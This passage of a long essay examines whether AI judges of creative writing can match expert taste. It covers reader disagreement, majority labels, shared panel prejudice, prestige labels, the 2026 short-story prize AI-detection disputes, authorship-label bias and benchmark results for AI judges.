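The profiles fell into two groups. Most general readers were in one, which gave weight to complex sentences, varied vocabulary and ease of reading. Most critics and professional writers were in the other, which gave more weight to thematic variety, sentence rhythm and mood. Literature students were spread across both. The grouping procedure did not use anyone's background, so the link with expertise did not come from the researchers' labels.

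The apparent difference between readers may have come partly from the stories, because each set of ratings had its own stories and its own kind of reader. The Torrance experts, for example, favoured the machine's story only 2% of the time, so any feature that separated *New Yorker* fiction from machine prose would have predicted their choices, whether or not they cared about it. The study in which Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts and general readers judge the same passages is better evidence that expertise changes taste. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their models show associations, not causes. They also did not test whether a reader's profile stays the same on a new collection of stories.

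### Shared and private taste in books

A much larger study, *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025), suggests that readers agree very little about books. It analysed 566,121 star ratings by about 67,000 Goodreads users. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30%. Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that a stranger's opinion is no help in finding an enjoyable book, and that "extreme perspectivism", the view that a book's quality is always relative to a reader, can be justified.

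The 30% is weaker evidence against a shared standard than it seems, because it measures how generous each reader is in general. A reader who gives every book five stars has no effect on which book ranks higher. Readers' preferences for particular books are part of the remaining two-thirds of the variation, but these data cannot separate them from noise. Really bad books are probably scarce in the data, because Goodreads users choose what they read and the books are professionally published.

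Practised readers agreed more. Among 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, differences between books accounted for 7.7% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 18%. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 28 such users would give a reliability of 0.70, compared with about 64 ordinary users. Hume would expect practice to increase agreement, though regular reviewers may also pick up opinions from one another.

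Rosenbusch and Korthals also examined the reasons people gave. They had GPT-4o record whether each of 26,699 fiction reviews mentioned things like boredom, confusion, characters or style. The same reviewer's comments on a different book predicted what a review mentioned better than another reviewer's comments on the same book did. They suspect that readers apply different criteria, not just different weights to the same criteria. That would make much of the disagreement a matter of taste, but a reviewer may notice a weak character and not mention it.

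### Describing a work and judging its merit

Experts' agreement also depends on the question. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) gathered published figures on human agreement for *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a study of which concepts one language model can convey to another. They used an AI agent to search for studies of criteria from creative writing, humour, peer review and other fields, and a second pass checked the figures against the papers. Among 679 criteria that models could convey, or seemed likely to with further scaling, human agreement was high (a coefficient of at least 0.80) for 4%, moderate for 43% and low (below 0.40) for 53%.

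The Torrance study supplied 131 of the 357 low results, and leaving it out would reduce the low share to roughly 45%. Many of the matches between criteria and published studies were also loose, because people might have rated a whole joke or story when the criterion concerned only one part of it.

The individual figures suggest that people find it easier to agree on what a work contains than on how good it is. Three trained coders agreed at 0.82 on whether television scenes contained parody, and two judges agreed at 0.78 on the meanings behind puns. Three comedians rating the originality of 240 jokes agreed at only 0.19, and large groups of raters agreed at 0.12 on how funny short texts were. If the same people had described the jokes alike but differed over their merit, error would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. But these figures come from different people and different texts,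 and training may have raised the parody coders' agreement.

### What a majority label keeps and loses

Majority voting works well against noise. Suppose a good ending deserves a pass, but each critic independently gives it one only 70% of the time because their attention sometimes lapses. The majority of three critics will be right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine will be right 90% of the time.

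By the same arithmetic, a majority vote can miss a flaw that only a few critics notice. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle flaw in a story, and only those who spot it fail the story. A majority will fail the story 22% of the time on a panel of three, but only 10% of the time on a panel of nine, even though there is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine spots the flaw. Adding critics makes it more likely that someone on the panel knows about the flaw but less likely that the label reflects it. When the majority passes the story, the critics who noticed the flaw look like poor judges, as Hume's two wine tasters did.

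When experts disagree because their tastes differ, a majority label records the more common preference as the correct answer. If 60% of qualified critics prefer clear endings and 40% prefer open ones, the majority of a panel of 101 critics chosen at random will favor clear endings about 98% of the time. An AI judge trained on such labels would learn that clear endings are better, even though 40% of the critics prefer open ones.

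Three critics judging two stories are enough to show the problem:

| | Story A | Story B | Matches with labels | Matches with individual verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' verdicts | 3 pass, 0 fail | 2 pass, 1 fail | | |
| Reference label | Pass | Pass | | |
| First AI judge | Pass | Pass | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
| Second AI judge | Pass | Fail | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 |

The labels make the first judge look perfect and the second no better than chance, though the first agrees with an individual critic only one more time than the second does. If the dissenter had found a real flaw in Story B, the second judge would be the better one. If the dissenter just had different taste, neither judge would be wrong. The labels don't distinguish these cases or even show that the critics disagreed.

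A unanimous panel of three does not prove a consensus. If 70% of all similar critics would pass a story, three chosen at random will all pass it 34% of the time. They will split two to one in its favour 44% of the time, and a majority will fail it the remaining 22% of the time.

### Agreement by training or selection

Researchers can raise agreement by training raters. For *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in machine-written stories, student annotators learned definitions from literary theory before classifying the characters. Two annotators labelled each story, and a third settled any disagreement. Training suits this task because the categories come from a particular theory, and someone who doesn't know the theory cannot apply them.

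No agreed theory determines how good a piece of creative work is. WritingPreferenceBench, a test set for judges of creative writing, gave its raters eight hours of training. The Consensual Assessment Technique forbids such training because agreement is supposed to come from the judges' own knowledge of the art. If instructors teach ten readers to mark down sentimental endings, the readers' later agreement shows that they learned the lesson, not that sentimental endings are worse.

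Some training can still improve a panel. A reader who learns how unreliable narrators work will make fewer errors about them without having to like them. Haswell similarly defends Diederich's later marking scale as a "common vocabulary" that would help teachers resolve their differences. Other scholars, including Haswell in earlier work, had criticised the 1961 study as reductive, and one complained that it set out to simplify and standardise evaluation. Researchers could check whether their training reduces error or changes stated taste by collecting verdicts and reasons before and after it. If readers begin to mention features they had missed, the training has reduced error. If they mention the same features but reverse their verdicts, it has probably changed their stated taste.

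Agreement also rises when researchers drop the works that raters dispute. In the earlier example of three critics who were unanimous on 60 stories and split on 40, Fleiss's kappa was 0.47. If the researchers discard the 40 split stories, it becomes 1, although no critic has changed a verdict. Researchers can reasonably do this because a two-to-one label may be little better than a guess, and an AI judge shouldn't lose marks for disagreeing with it. But differences of taste and overlooked flaws are most likely to appear in the disputed stories, so the judge's score then reflects only the easy cases.

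Choosing which works to compare can have a similar effect. In *LogiStory* (2026), a paper on turning stories into sequences of images, 30 people rated the output of eight systems, and their agreement on aesthetic appeal was 0.60. When the researchers recalculated the figure for only four of the systems, it rose to 0.86. They attribute the lower figure to systems whose images looked alike. The higher figure shows that people agree about large differences, but not that they would agree about small ones. Amabile's technique also uses works of varied quality, so the methods here differ in degree, but its panels rate every work in the pool, including those they disagree about.

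### Predicting the split or the individual

An AI judge can predict what share of critics would pass a work instead of predicting the majority's verdict. Squared error is a standard way to score such predictions, counting each pass as 1 and each fail as 0. If 60% of critics would pass a story, a judge that predicts 1 has an expected squared error of 0.40, while one that predicts 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, the lowest possible. This scoring rewards a judge for reporting disagreement accurately.

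But measuring the share takes a large panel. Even with ten critics, the margin of error around 60% is about 30 percentage points either way. The share also doesn't show why critics disagree. They could split 60 to 40 because two schools of criticism judge the story differently, or because none of them were paying close attention.

A judge that models each expert separately can preserve more of this information. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 48 Torrance stories in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*. They used five of the 14 questions, mostly about originality, which gave them 720 verdicts with written explanations. An ordinary fine-tuned model, given the story, the question and a number identifying the expert, agreed with the experts' verdicts at kappas between 0.11 and 0.17. Adding a "curiosity score", which measures how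 far a model's output shifts when it is given an expert's explanation, raised kappa to between 0.36 and 0.43.

The improvement may have little to do with knowing the expert's taste. In the paper's formula, the curiosity score depends on the expert's written explanation of the same verdict the model has to predict. A complaint about a predictable plot largely gives away a "no", and a new story would have no explanation to read. Ten experts also took part in the original study, but the identifying numbers run only from 1 to 3, so the same number may stand for different people on different stories. In a convincing test, a judge would predict a named critic's verdicts on unread stories from that critic's earlier verdicts alone, and would do better than a judge that always predicts the panel's average opinion.

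### Whether a judge for every taste is a standard

If every expert has a separate AI judge, someone can defend almost any story by finding a judge that rates it highly. A standard of taste is supposed to settle at least some disputes. A personalised judge also copies an expert's blind spots and prejudices as closely as the expert's taste. Using the majority label would at least filter out a prejudice that only one expert held.

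Defenders can reply that the number of tastes may be small. Diederich and colleagues found only five schools among 53 readers, along with a common core of agreement. Marco and colleagues and Rosenbusch and Korthals both describe a position called "mild perspectivism", on which each group of readers has its own consistent scale of quality. On this view, an AI judge could report one score for each group, and a story that every group rejected would be bad. Researchers would still have to decide which groups deserve a score, and they would need something like Hume's five qualities to do so, because a group's consistency does not show that its members read well.

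Training a reward model usually requires a single score for each text, which makes it harder to avoid deciding how to treat disagreement among critics. If two critics give one story 1 and 5, and both give another story 3, the stories have the same average. Training on the averages does not teach a model to prefer a story that one critic loves to a story that both find acceptable. Developers who want the model to prefer the story one critic loves have to give that critic's taste more weight, and those who want it to prefer the story both find acceptable have to penalise disagreement.

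## Prejudices that a whole panel shares

When experts disagree, researchers know that the reference label needs explaining. A prejudice that the whole panel shares is harder to notice because it makes the experts agree. For example, they might all like a fashionable kind of prose or respect a famous magazine, and let that affect their scores regardless of the work's quality. Averaging the scores does not correct this, because every expert leans the same way.

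### What averaging leaves in place

Suppose that each expert's score for a work is

X = 0.6Q + 0.5B + e

Q is the work's quality and B is a feature that the panel is prejudiced in favour of. Both have a variance of 1, and they are unrelated. The noise, e, has a variance of 0.39 and is independent across experts. The variance of a single score is then 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.39 = 1.

Two experts' scores differ only in noise, so they correlate at 0.61. When ten experts average their scores, the noise variance shrinks to 0.039 but the shared variance stays at 0.61. The reliability of the mean is 0.61/0.649, or 0.94, which would count as excellent in creativity research even though prejudice makes up 0.25 of the 0.61.

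| Number of experts | Reliability of their mean | Correlation of the mean with quality | Correlation of the mean with the prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Adding experts makes the panel's mean rating a better measure of both quality and the shared prejudice, but its correlation with quality can never exceed 0.6/√0.61, or 0.77.

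Suppose researchers compare two AI judges with the panel of ten. The first measures quality perfectly and ignores B, and its scores correlate with the panel's mean at 0.74. The second copies the panel's mixture, 0.6Q + 0.5B, and its scores correlate with the mean at 0.97. Anyone who chose by agreement would pick the second judge, although its scores correlate with quality at only 0.77. The first judge would look no better than an ordinary expert, whose scores correlate at 0.75 with the mean of the other nine.

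Training a judge on the panel's scores leads to the same result, because the best way to predict those scores is to copy the panel's mixture of quality and prejudice. The judge can learn only prejudices about features it can detect in the works, so it might learn to favour long sentences but not names that the researchers removed. If developers then use the judge as a reward model, it will reward both quality and the favoured feature. Works that it scores one standard deviation above average will be, on average, 0.77 standard deviations better in quality and 0.64 higher in the favoured feature.

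These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that quality is a single scale, that all the experts give it the same weight, and that the favoured feature is uncorrelated with quality. If the feature and quality correlated at 0.5, as they might if good writers tended to write longer sentences, the mean of ten experts' scores would correlate with quality at 0.87. If they correlated at −0.5, the figure would be 0.59. Researchers can't tell from the ratings which case they are in. Experts with no prejudice, whose scores were 0.78Q plus the same noise, would agree with one another just as closely.

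### Addison and Bunyan

Hume's essay seems to contain a shared prejudice of his time. He was as sure that Addison was better than Bunyan as he was that Milton was better than Ogilby. Later critics agreed with him about Milton but came to prefer Bunyan to Addison. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678) became a classic, while Addison's essays, once a model of polite prose, lost most of their readers. In the 1830s the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay ranked Bunyan and Milton as the two great creative minds of late seventeenth-century England.

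Bunyan was a tinker and Puritan preacher with little schooling. Hume's circle prized elegance and distrusted religious fervour, so they had reasons to look down on him that had little to do with *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Ordinary readers had loved the book all along. Macaulay later wrote that it was perhaps the only book on which the educated minority had, after a century, come round to the opinion of the common people.

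Some educated readers had also dissented. Samuel Johnson, the leading English critic of the day, admired *The Pilgrim's Progress*. But if most of a panel in 1757 had shared Hume's opinion, the majority label would have favoured Addison, and an AI judge that agreed with Johnson would have lost marks.

The reversal does not prove that the later critics were right, since they may have had their own prejudice in favour of plain speech and humble origins. By Hume's test of time, though, Bunyan has done better than Addison. Hume's theory can explain the mistake as the result of prejudice among the critics of 1757. But Hume could not see that prejudice, even though he had thought about the subject more than almost anyone.

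### The order of performance

Some shared prejudices come from the way a competition is run rather than from the judges' class or education. In *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the piano finals of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels. Twelve finalists play over several evenings in an order drawn by lot, so the order should be unrelated to talent. Yet it helped predict the final ranking, and pianists who played at the start tended to do worse. One likely reason is that all the finalists play the same new concerto, written for the competition, and the jury gets to know it better during the week.

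A jury at a live concert has to hear the pianists in the same order, so the advantage of playing late does not show up as disagreement among the judges. Amabile's technique avoids this by having each judge rate the works in a different random order. Different works then come late for different judges, which turns the shared prejudice into noise that averaging can reduce.

Ginsburgh and van Ours also followed the pianists' later careers. Because the draw was random, they could separate the effect of a high rank from that of talent, and they found that a high rank brought more success regardless of talent. Anyone who used these pianists' later reputations to measure their quality would therefore partly be measuring luck in the draw.

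### Prestige as the reference label

Researchers who use prestige as the reference label take that risk. The clearest example is the set of 90 poems that Sawicki and colleagues used, in which a poem counted as good, medium or bad according to where it had appeared. Carolyn Lamb, Daniel Brown and Charles Clarke assembled the set in 2015, and for the "bad" group they chose poems from the beginners' forum that had received no positive comments.

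Lamb's team asked non-experts to rate the poems on nine criteria. The poems from *Poetry* magazine tended to score lower on quality and most of the other criteria, including skill and enjoyment, but higher on novelty. The non-experts had noticed something different about these poems, but they did not like it. They may have lacked the practice to appreciate the poems, or the magazine's editors may have had a professional taste for novelty that other readers had no reason to share. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it uses the editors' choices to define quality.

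Sawicki and colleagues then gave the poems to language models. In one experiment, a model read a single poem and guessed which kind of venue it came from. In others, it scored and ranked a batch of poems. For the best results, the researchers drew 100 batches of fifteen, with five poems from each group, and averaged each poem's rank across the batches that included it.

| Who judged, and how | Rank correlation with venue |
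|---|---|
| Non-experts, enjoyment | −0.45 |
| Non-experts, quality | −0.33 |
| Non-experts, novelty | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus, one poem at a time | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, one poem at a time | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, quality, all 90 poems at once | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, quality, batches of fifteen | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Opus, quality, batches of fifteen | 0.87 |

Sawicki and colleagues conclude that the models have "a meaningful understanding of poetic quality", but they report no check for whether the models recognised the poems. The models may have recognised some, since all of them had been online or in print for years before the models' training. The models probably also saw the poets' names, because the prompts asked for a list of the poems' filenames in a format that gave each poem's author and title. If so, the prompts broke the technique's rule of anonymity, and a model could have scored a poet's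 reputation.

The scores suggest that recognition was not the main cause. If a model had sorted every batch of fifteen perfectly, with 15 points for first place and 1 for last, the three groups would have averaged 13, 8 and 3. Claude's averages for quality were 11.7, 9.1 and 3.3. It put nearly all the beginners' poems at the bottom but often mixed up the two groups of magazine poems, although recognition should have helped most with poems from *Poetry*, the most famous venue. Still, people often post on forums under usernames, and if the filenames included these, Claude could have used them to identify the beginners.

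Another result suggests that the models' answers did not closely follow the questions. The researchers asked two opposite questions, how unlike other poems each poem was and how similar it was to them, but the reported averages put the groups in the same order both times, with the poems from *Poetry* first. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales without saying so, Claude seems to have answered both questions from a general impression of merit or prestige.

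An AI judge can also learn a bias toward prestige directly from its training data. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built a reward model from machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited and scored from 1 to 10. None of the paragraphs were written entirely by people, so the researchers thought the model had not fully learned to reward the best human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by creative writing students who had published in respected magazines, each scored 7.5, halfway between average and best. These scores followed the writers' credentials, so a dull paragraph by a prizewinner would have received the same score as a brilliant one.

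Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the retrained model to compare award-winning writers with language models. The writers' passages had a median score of 8.9. The language models' medians ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 with short prompts, and the newest models reached about 7 with detailed outlines. Students given the same outlines reached 8.6. The researchers conclude that language models are still far behind trained writers.

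They point out that the reward model had trained on only five of the 50 authors, so it must have learned something that applies to the others. It also scored the students well above 7.5, so it was not just repeating the assigned scores. But every wholly human paragraph in its training data had a score of at least 7.5, so the model could have learned to recognise human literary prose and score it highly, whether or not a passage was good. The conclusion may well be true, but the scores of a judge trained on these labels are weak evidence for it.

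### The prize disputes of 2026

Anyone who uses prestige labels assumes that prize panels and editors can recognise good writing. In 2026 two well-known short-story prizes had to defend that assumption in public.

A team of readers and then a panel of five judges cut 7,806 entries for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize to five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?*. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. One judge praised its language as "sublime", according to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT*. Soon after the magazine *Granta* published the story in May, readers began to say it sounded like ChatGPT. The detection program Pangram classed the whole story as machine-written, and two of the other four regional winners as wholly or partly machine-written. When a Pangram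 scientist tested the 75 regional winners since 2012 for *The Atlantic*, the program flagged none from before 2025.

The writers denied using AI. Nazir said the story came from childhood memories. He also said he writes mostly by dictating into his phone (The Indian Express, *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’*, 2026). The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June its director-general announced that the foundation was satisfied none of them had used AI to write the stories (Farook, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Nazir then won the overall prize. *Granta* ended its partnership with the foundation, which has postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to January while it reviews its rules (The Indian Express, *AI scandal fallout*).

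The Caine Prize for African Writing had a similar dispute. The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won it in October for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father whose passion for aquarium fish deepens his family's poverty. Days later, Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza said the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life. To critics who found it unlike his earlier writing, he replied that writers can change style and improve over five years (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI*).

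The prize's trustees cleared him on 11 November. They said on the Caine Prize's *Press* page that an independent forensic investigator had analysed four drafts, representing up to 27 hours of work, and that the review found no evidence of generative AI. *The Atlantic* has defended its article, telling NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026) that raising the possibility was in the public interest because Pangram had classed all 25 earlier winners as human. The outcome was different at the Prix Goncourt, the most prestigious French literary award, whose organisers investigated a novel by Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, though he too denies using AI.

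People who trust the detector and people who trust the reviews rely on different evidence. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which says the judges lack taste, reports that Pangram wrongly flags only one human text in 24,000. It also reports that Pangram's chief executive offered to withdraw the accusations against the Commonwealth winners if the foundation shared convincing evidence, and that the foundation declined. Outsiders therefore can't check the foundation's review. But a detector's score can't show how a particular story was written, while drafts and interviews can provide evidence of that. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warns against accusing a writer on a detector's score alone.

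Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the accusations reflected racism. The Algorithmic Bridge replies that a program that passed every previous Caine winner is unlikely to be biased against African writers. That is a fair defence of the software, but people still decide whose stories to test and publicise.

### Poor judgment or a reaction to the author?

The critics thought the panels had chosen badly, whoever wrote the stories. A critic in New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) complained that something hums, hushes or holds its breath in nearly every sentence of "The Serpent in the Grove", and that its similes rarely match anything a person might perceive. A *Financial Times* columnist, in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren't inevitably 'not art'*, reacted similarly to the description of a woman as "big in the way of women who never apologise to furniture".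 The columnist compared the prose to a teenager's imitation of Raymond Chandler, and wondered more about whether a human had judged the story than whether one had written it.

This is the best evidence against the panel's discernment, because other readers can look up the phrases and judge for themselves, as Hume's townspeople could look into the cask. It also does not depend on who wrote the story. Proof that a machine wrote it would have shown less than many of the critics assumed, because a panel could choose a machine's story on merit. In the 2025 study of experts and general readers, experts who did not know which passages were human preferred the fine-tuned model's writing.

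The judges had one clear advantage over the critics. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) says the judging is anonymous, so the judges could not react to who Nazir was. Most of the critics read the story after the accusation had spread, and they may have disliked some of its features only because they had come to associate them with chatbots. *The serpent in the code*, published by Global Voices, counts about 28 dashes in the story's 3,385 words, asks who decides how many are too many, and notes that Caribbean speech often wanders before it reaches the point.

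Experiments that change only the stated author show how strong such reactions can be. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the named style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the true names, and some saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's version was labelled as Queneau's.

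| Share choosing the AI version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models reacted more strongly to the labels than people did on average. The models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so respect for Queneau's name alone does not explain it. In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by each of the 14, and swapping the labels changed the result by 25.8 points.

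The models' reasons changed along with their choices. When GPT-4's Cockney version was correctly labeled, they chose it 23% of the time and described it as standard English with some slang. When it was labeled as human, they chose it 90% of the time and described it as natural and the translator's heavier dialect as a caricature. In another exercise, which banned the letter "e", GPT-4 used the letter nine times. The models chose this failed version 29% of the time under its true label and 64% under a human one, and some described it as following the rule. People seem to have checked for the letter, which anyone could do, and they were less forgiving of the failed version when they thought a human had written it.

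Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity from their training, including the human preferences developers use to align them. The experiment can't show where the bias came from, but the model of shared prejudice would predict it if people's dislike of machine work affected the verdicts in the training data. Because of this bias, researchers should hide authors' names from an AI judge as well as from the panel. A judge that passed a blind test might also behave quite differently once it could see who wrote what.

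The results give a reason to discount the critics' verdicts in the prize disputes somewhat, but they do not show that the critics were wrong. A shift of 13.7 points would reverse some mild preferences, but it is too small to explain why so many readers found the prose absurd. The participants were also matching passages to a style rather than saying how much they liked them. The judges had a choice to defend by the time the controversy began, so their later praise of the story is weaker evidence than their blind verdict. A better test would be to show the winning story and several rejected entries, without names, to critics who had not heard of the dispute.

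### Whether prizes reward a formula

Some critics explained the panels' choices differently, saying that prizes of this kind prefer formulaic postcolonial fiction, which a machine can easily imitate. The worry is older than AI writing. Modern Ghana's *NoViolet Bulawayo wins the best of 25 years of the Caine Prize* reports that Bulawayo's "Hitting Budapest", the 2011 winner, raised the question of whether its power lay in its narration or in a global appetite for stories of African suffering. A later panel unanimously chose it as the best of the prize's first 25 winners. That choice is strong evidence of the story's standing, but it cannot rule out a shared bias toward such stories, because the panel chose only among stories that earlier Caine panels had picked.

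In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) tested the charge by rereading every Commonwealth winner since 2012. Kejera was on the 2020 shortlist and so had a personal interest in the answer. Most of the stories were literary fiction with little plot and reflective characters, many of whom longed for distant relatives, and only one was science fiction. But Kejera found their forms too varied to call them formulaic. One tells the story of a worker's suicide in reverse order, and another is about a bird who becomes a woman.

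Kejera also noticed that the stories tend to reach their main point within two paragraphs. First readers, who are often volunteers with hundreds of entries to read, favour stories they can judge quickly. If Kejera is right, this is a shared prejudice, because it comes from the readers' workload and has nothing to do with how good a story is. It would affect readers from every country alike. An AI judge doesn't have that workload, but if it were trained on the winners, it would learn to prefer quick openings too.

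### What blind and varied panels can do

Good procedure can remove many of these prejudices. Researchers can hide names, shuffle the works, and recruit different kinds of experts, because prejudices that differ between experts partly cancel in the average. The model from the start of this section shows how much they cancel. Each panel below has ten experts who give quality a weight of 0.6 and their own prejudice a weight of 0.5, and different prejudices are unrelated.

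| Panel of ten | Reliability of the mean | Correlation of the mean with quality |
|---|---|---|
| All share one prejudice | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Two groups of five, each with its own prejudice | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Each has a different prejudice | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Individually, the experts in the bottom row are no fairer than those in the top row, but their average is a much better guide to quality. That average is also less reliable, so a researcher who picked the panel with the highest reliability would pick the worst one. Dropping a rater who keeps disagreeing with the rest can also make a panel worse, since that rater may be the only one without the shared prejudice.

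The Commonwealth prize follows much of this advice. Farook explains that its first readers include translators and people who read in languages other than English, its judges come from each region, and at least seven people read each winning story. But the judges choose the winners together, so their verdict is closer to a single decision than to five independent ones.

Variety also helps only where prejudices differ. Judges from five regions may all have learned to admire the same magazines, which would make them more like the panel in the top row of the table than their regions suggest. To test for this, researchers can have separate panels from different backgrounds rate the same works. If poets, genre novelists and booksellers each agree within their own group but not across groups, at least some of the groups are responding to something besides a common standard of quality. If all the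 groups agree, a prejudice peculiar to one of them is less likely to explain the agreement, though they could still share the prejudices of their time, as many of Hume's contemporaries probably did about Bunyan.

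## How closely AI judges have matched experts

Premise 3 of the argument for trusting a validated judge starts from a match between the judge's verdicts and a panel's. Researchers have measured that match for stories, very short literary texts, marketing ideas and images. In some studies, the models agreed with people about as well as another person would have. In one, they preferred the kind of story the experts rated lower. The choice of human raters and material probably explains as much of this variation as the choice of model.

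### Who the human raters were

Papers often report "human agreement" whether the humans were professionals or anonymous voters. In *LitBench*, which first appeared in 2025 and came out at a conference in 2026, Fein and colleagues counted one story as better than another if it had more votes from users of a Reddit forum where people write stories to a prompt. *Creativity Benchmark* instead used 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy, recruited through professional bodies.

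Most of the other raters fall somewhere in between, even where a paper calls them experts. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) used two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. For images, *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (Jiang and Chen, 2025) recruited 18 people with "general knowledge of fine art". The two raters for *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* were among its authors, who say they have no formal training in Persian literature. A more critical follow-up by Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, used five graduate students who are native speakers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took its creative-writing pairs from WritingPreferenceBench,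 whose raters were trained for the task.

| Study | Works | People with one another | AI judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 2,480 pairs of stories | – | 58–73% untrained, 78% trained |
| Chen and colleagues | 526 pairs of longer texts | – | 51–64% |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | 431 five-sentence stories | 0.62–0.90 (experts) | Opposite preference to the experts' |
| *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* | 200 short texts | 0.42–0.78 | 0.39–0.69 (Claude), −0.26–0.67 (GPT-4o) |
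| Modarres and colleagues | 200 short texts | 0.40–0.56 (mean of five) | 0.07–0.40 |
| *Creativity Benchmark* | 11,012 pairs of marketing ideas | – | 0.04–0.63 |
| Jiang and Chen | Images by ten programs | – | 0.22–0.51 with a plain prompt |

The percentages show how often the judge made the same choice as the people when comparing a pair, so guessing would score 50%. The other figures are correlations or reliabilities of different kinds, so they are only roughly comparable. Of these studies, only the one by Chen and colleagues tested models released in 2026. The others tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may no longer hold.

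### Choosing the better of two stories

A story posted early on Reddit has more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the later story had won. They also required a vote gap of at least 25%. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length gave no advantage. On the final set, which contains only stories by people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge not trained for the task, picking the winning story in 73% of pairs. Two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, scored 58% and 60%.

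Vote totals don't show how often two readers would agree, so nobody can say how close 73% is to the highest agreement possible. The judges may also have been predicting a crowd's votes rather than exercising taste. The researchers tried six prompts, three of which asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, and kept the one that worked best for each family of models.

Reward models trained on earlier Reddit votes reached 78%, but they did much less well on stories written by AI. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the reward models picked the best and worst of each set of 64. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they chose the story the reward model had ranked best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. One person's choice is noisier than a total of votes, which would lower the figure for any judge, but stories from opposite ends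 of a ranking of 64 should be fairly easy to tell apart. The reward model's training on human writing seems to have carried over only weakly to machine writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested scored lower than Claude had on *LitBench*, though on different texts, in Chinese and English. Three models from 2026, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, agreed with the human raters on 59%, 58% and 56% of pairs. The best result, 64%, came from Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model, and GPT-5.2 reached only 53%. With 526 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Stronger models have come out since.

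The order of the texts strongly affected some of these judges' verdicts. When the researchers swapped the two texts in each pair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position both times on 62% of pairs, so it was right once and wrong once on each. To reach 58% overall, it must have been right on about 72% of the remaining pairs. Kimi-K2.6 picked a different text after the swap on only 11% of pairs, but by the same arithmetic it was right on just 57% of the rest. A researcher could therefore get more use out of DeepSeek's model by accepting only its consistent verdicts and sending the other pairs to people, although the consistent verdicts are probably on easier pairs.

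### Models that side with non-experts

Ismayilzada and colleagues had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two experts and three AI judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all 431 usable stories from 1 to 5. Ninety-six non-experts rated 273 of them, with five reading each story. None of the raters knew who had written each story, and the researchers asked them to guess whether the author was human.

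| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of machine stories | Reliability of ratings | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.62–0.90 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.43–0.71 | 81% |
| Three AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 0.86–0.94 | 71% |

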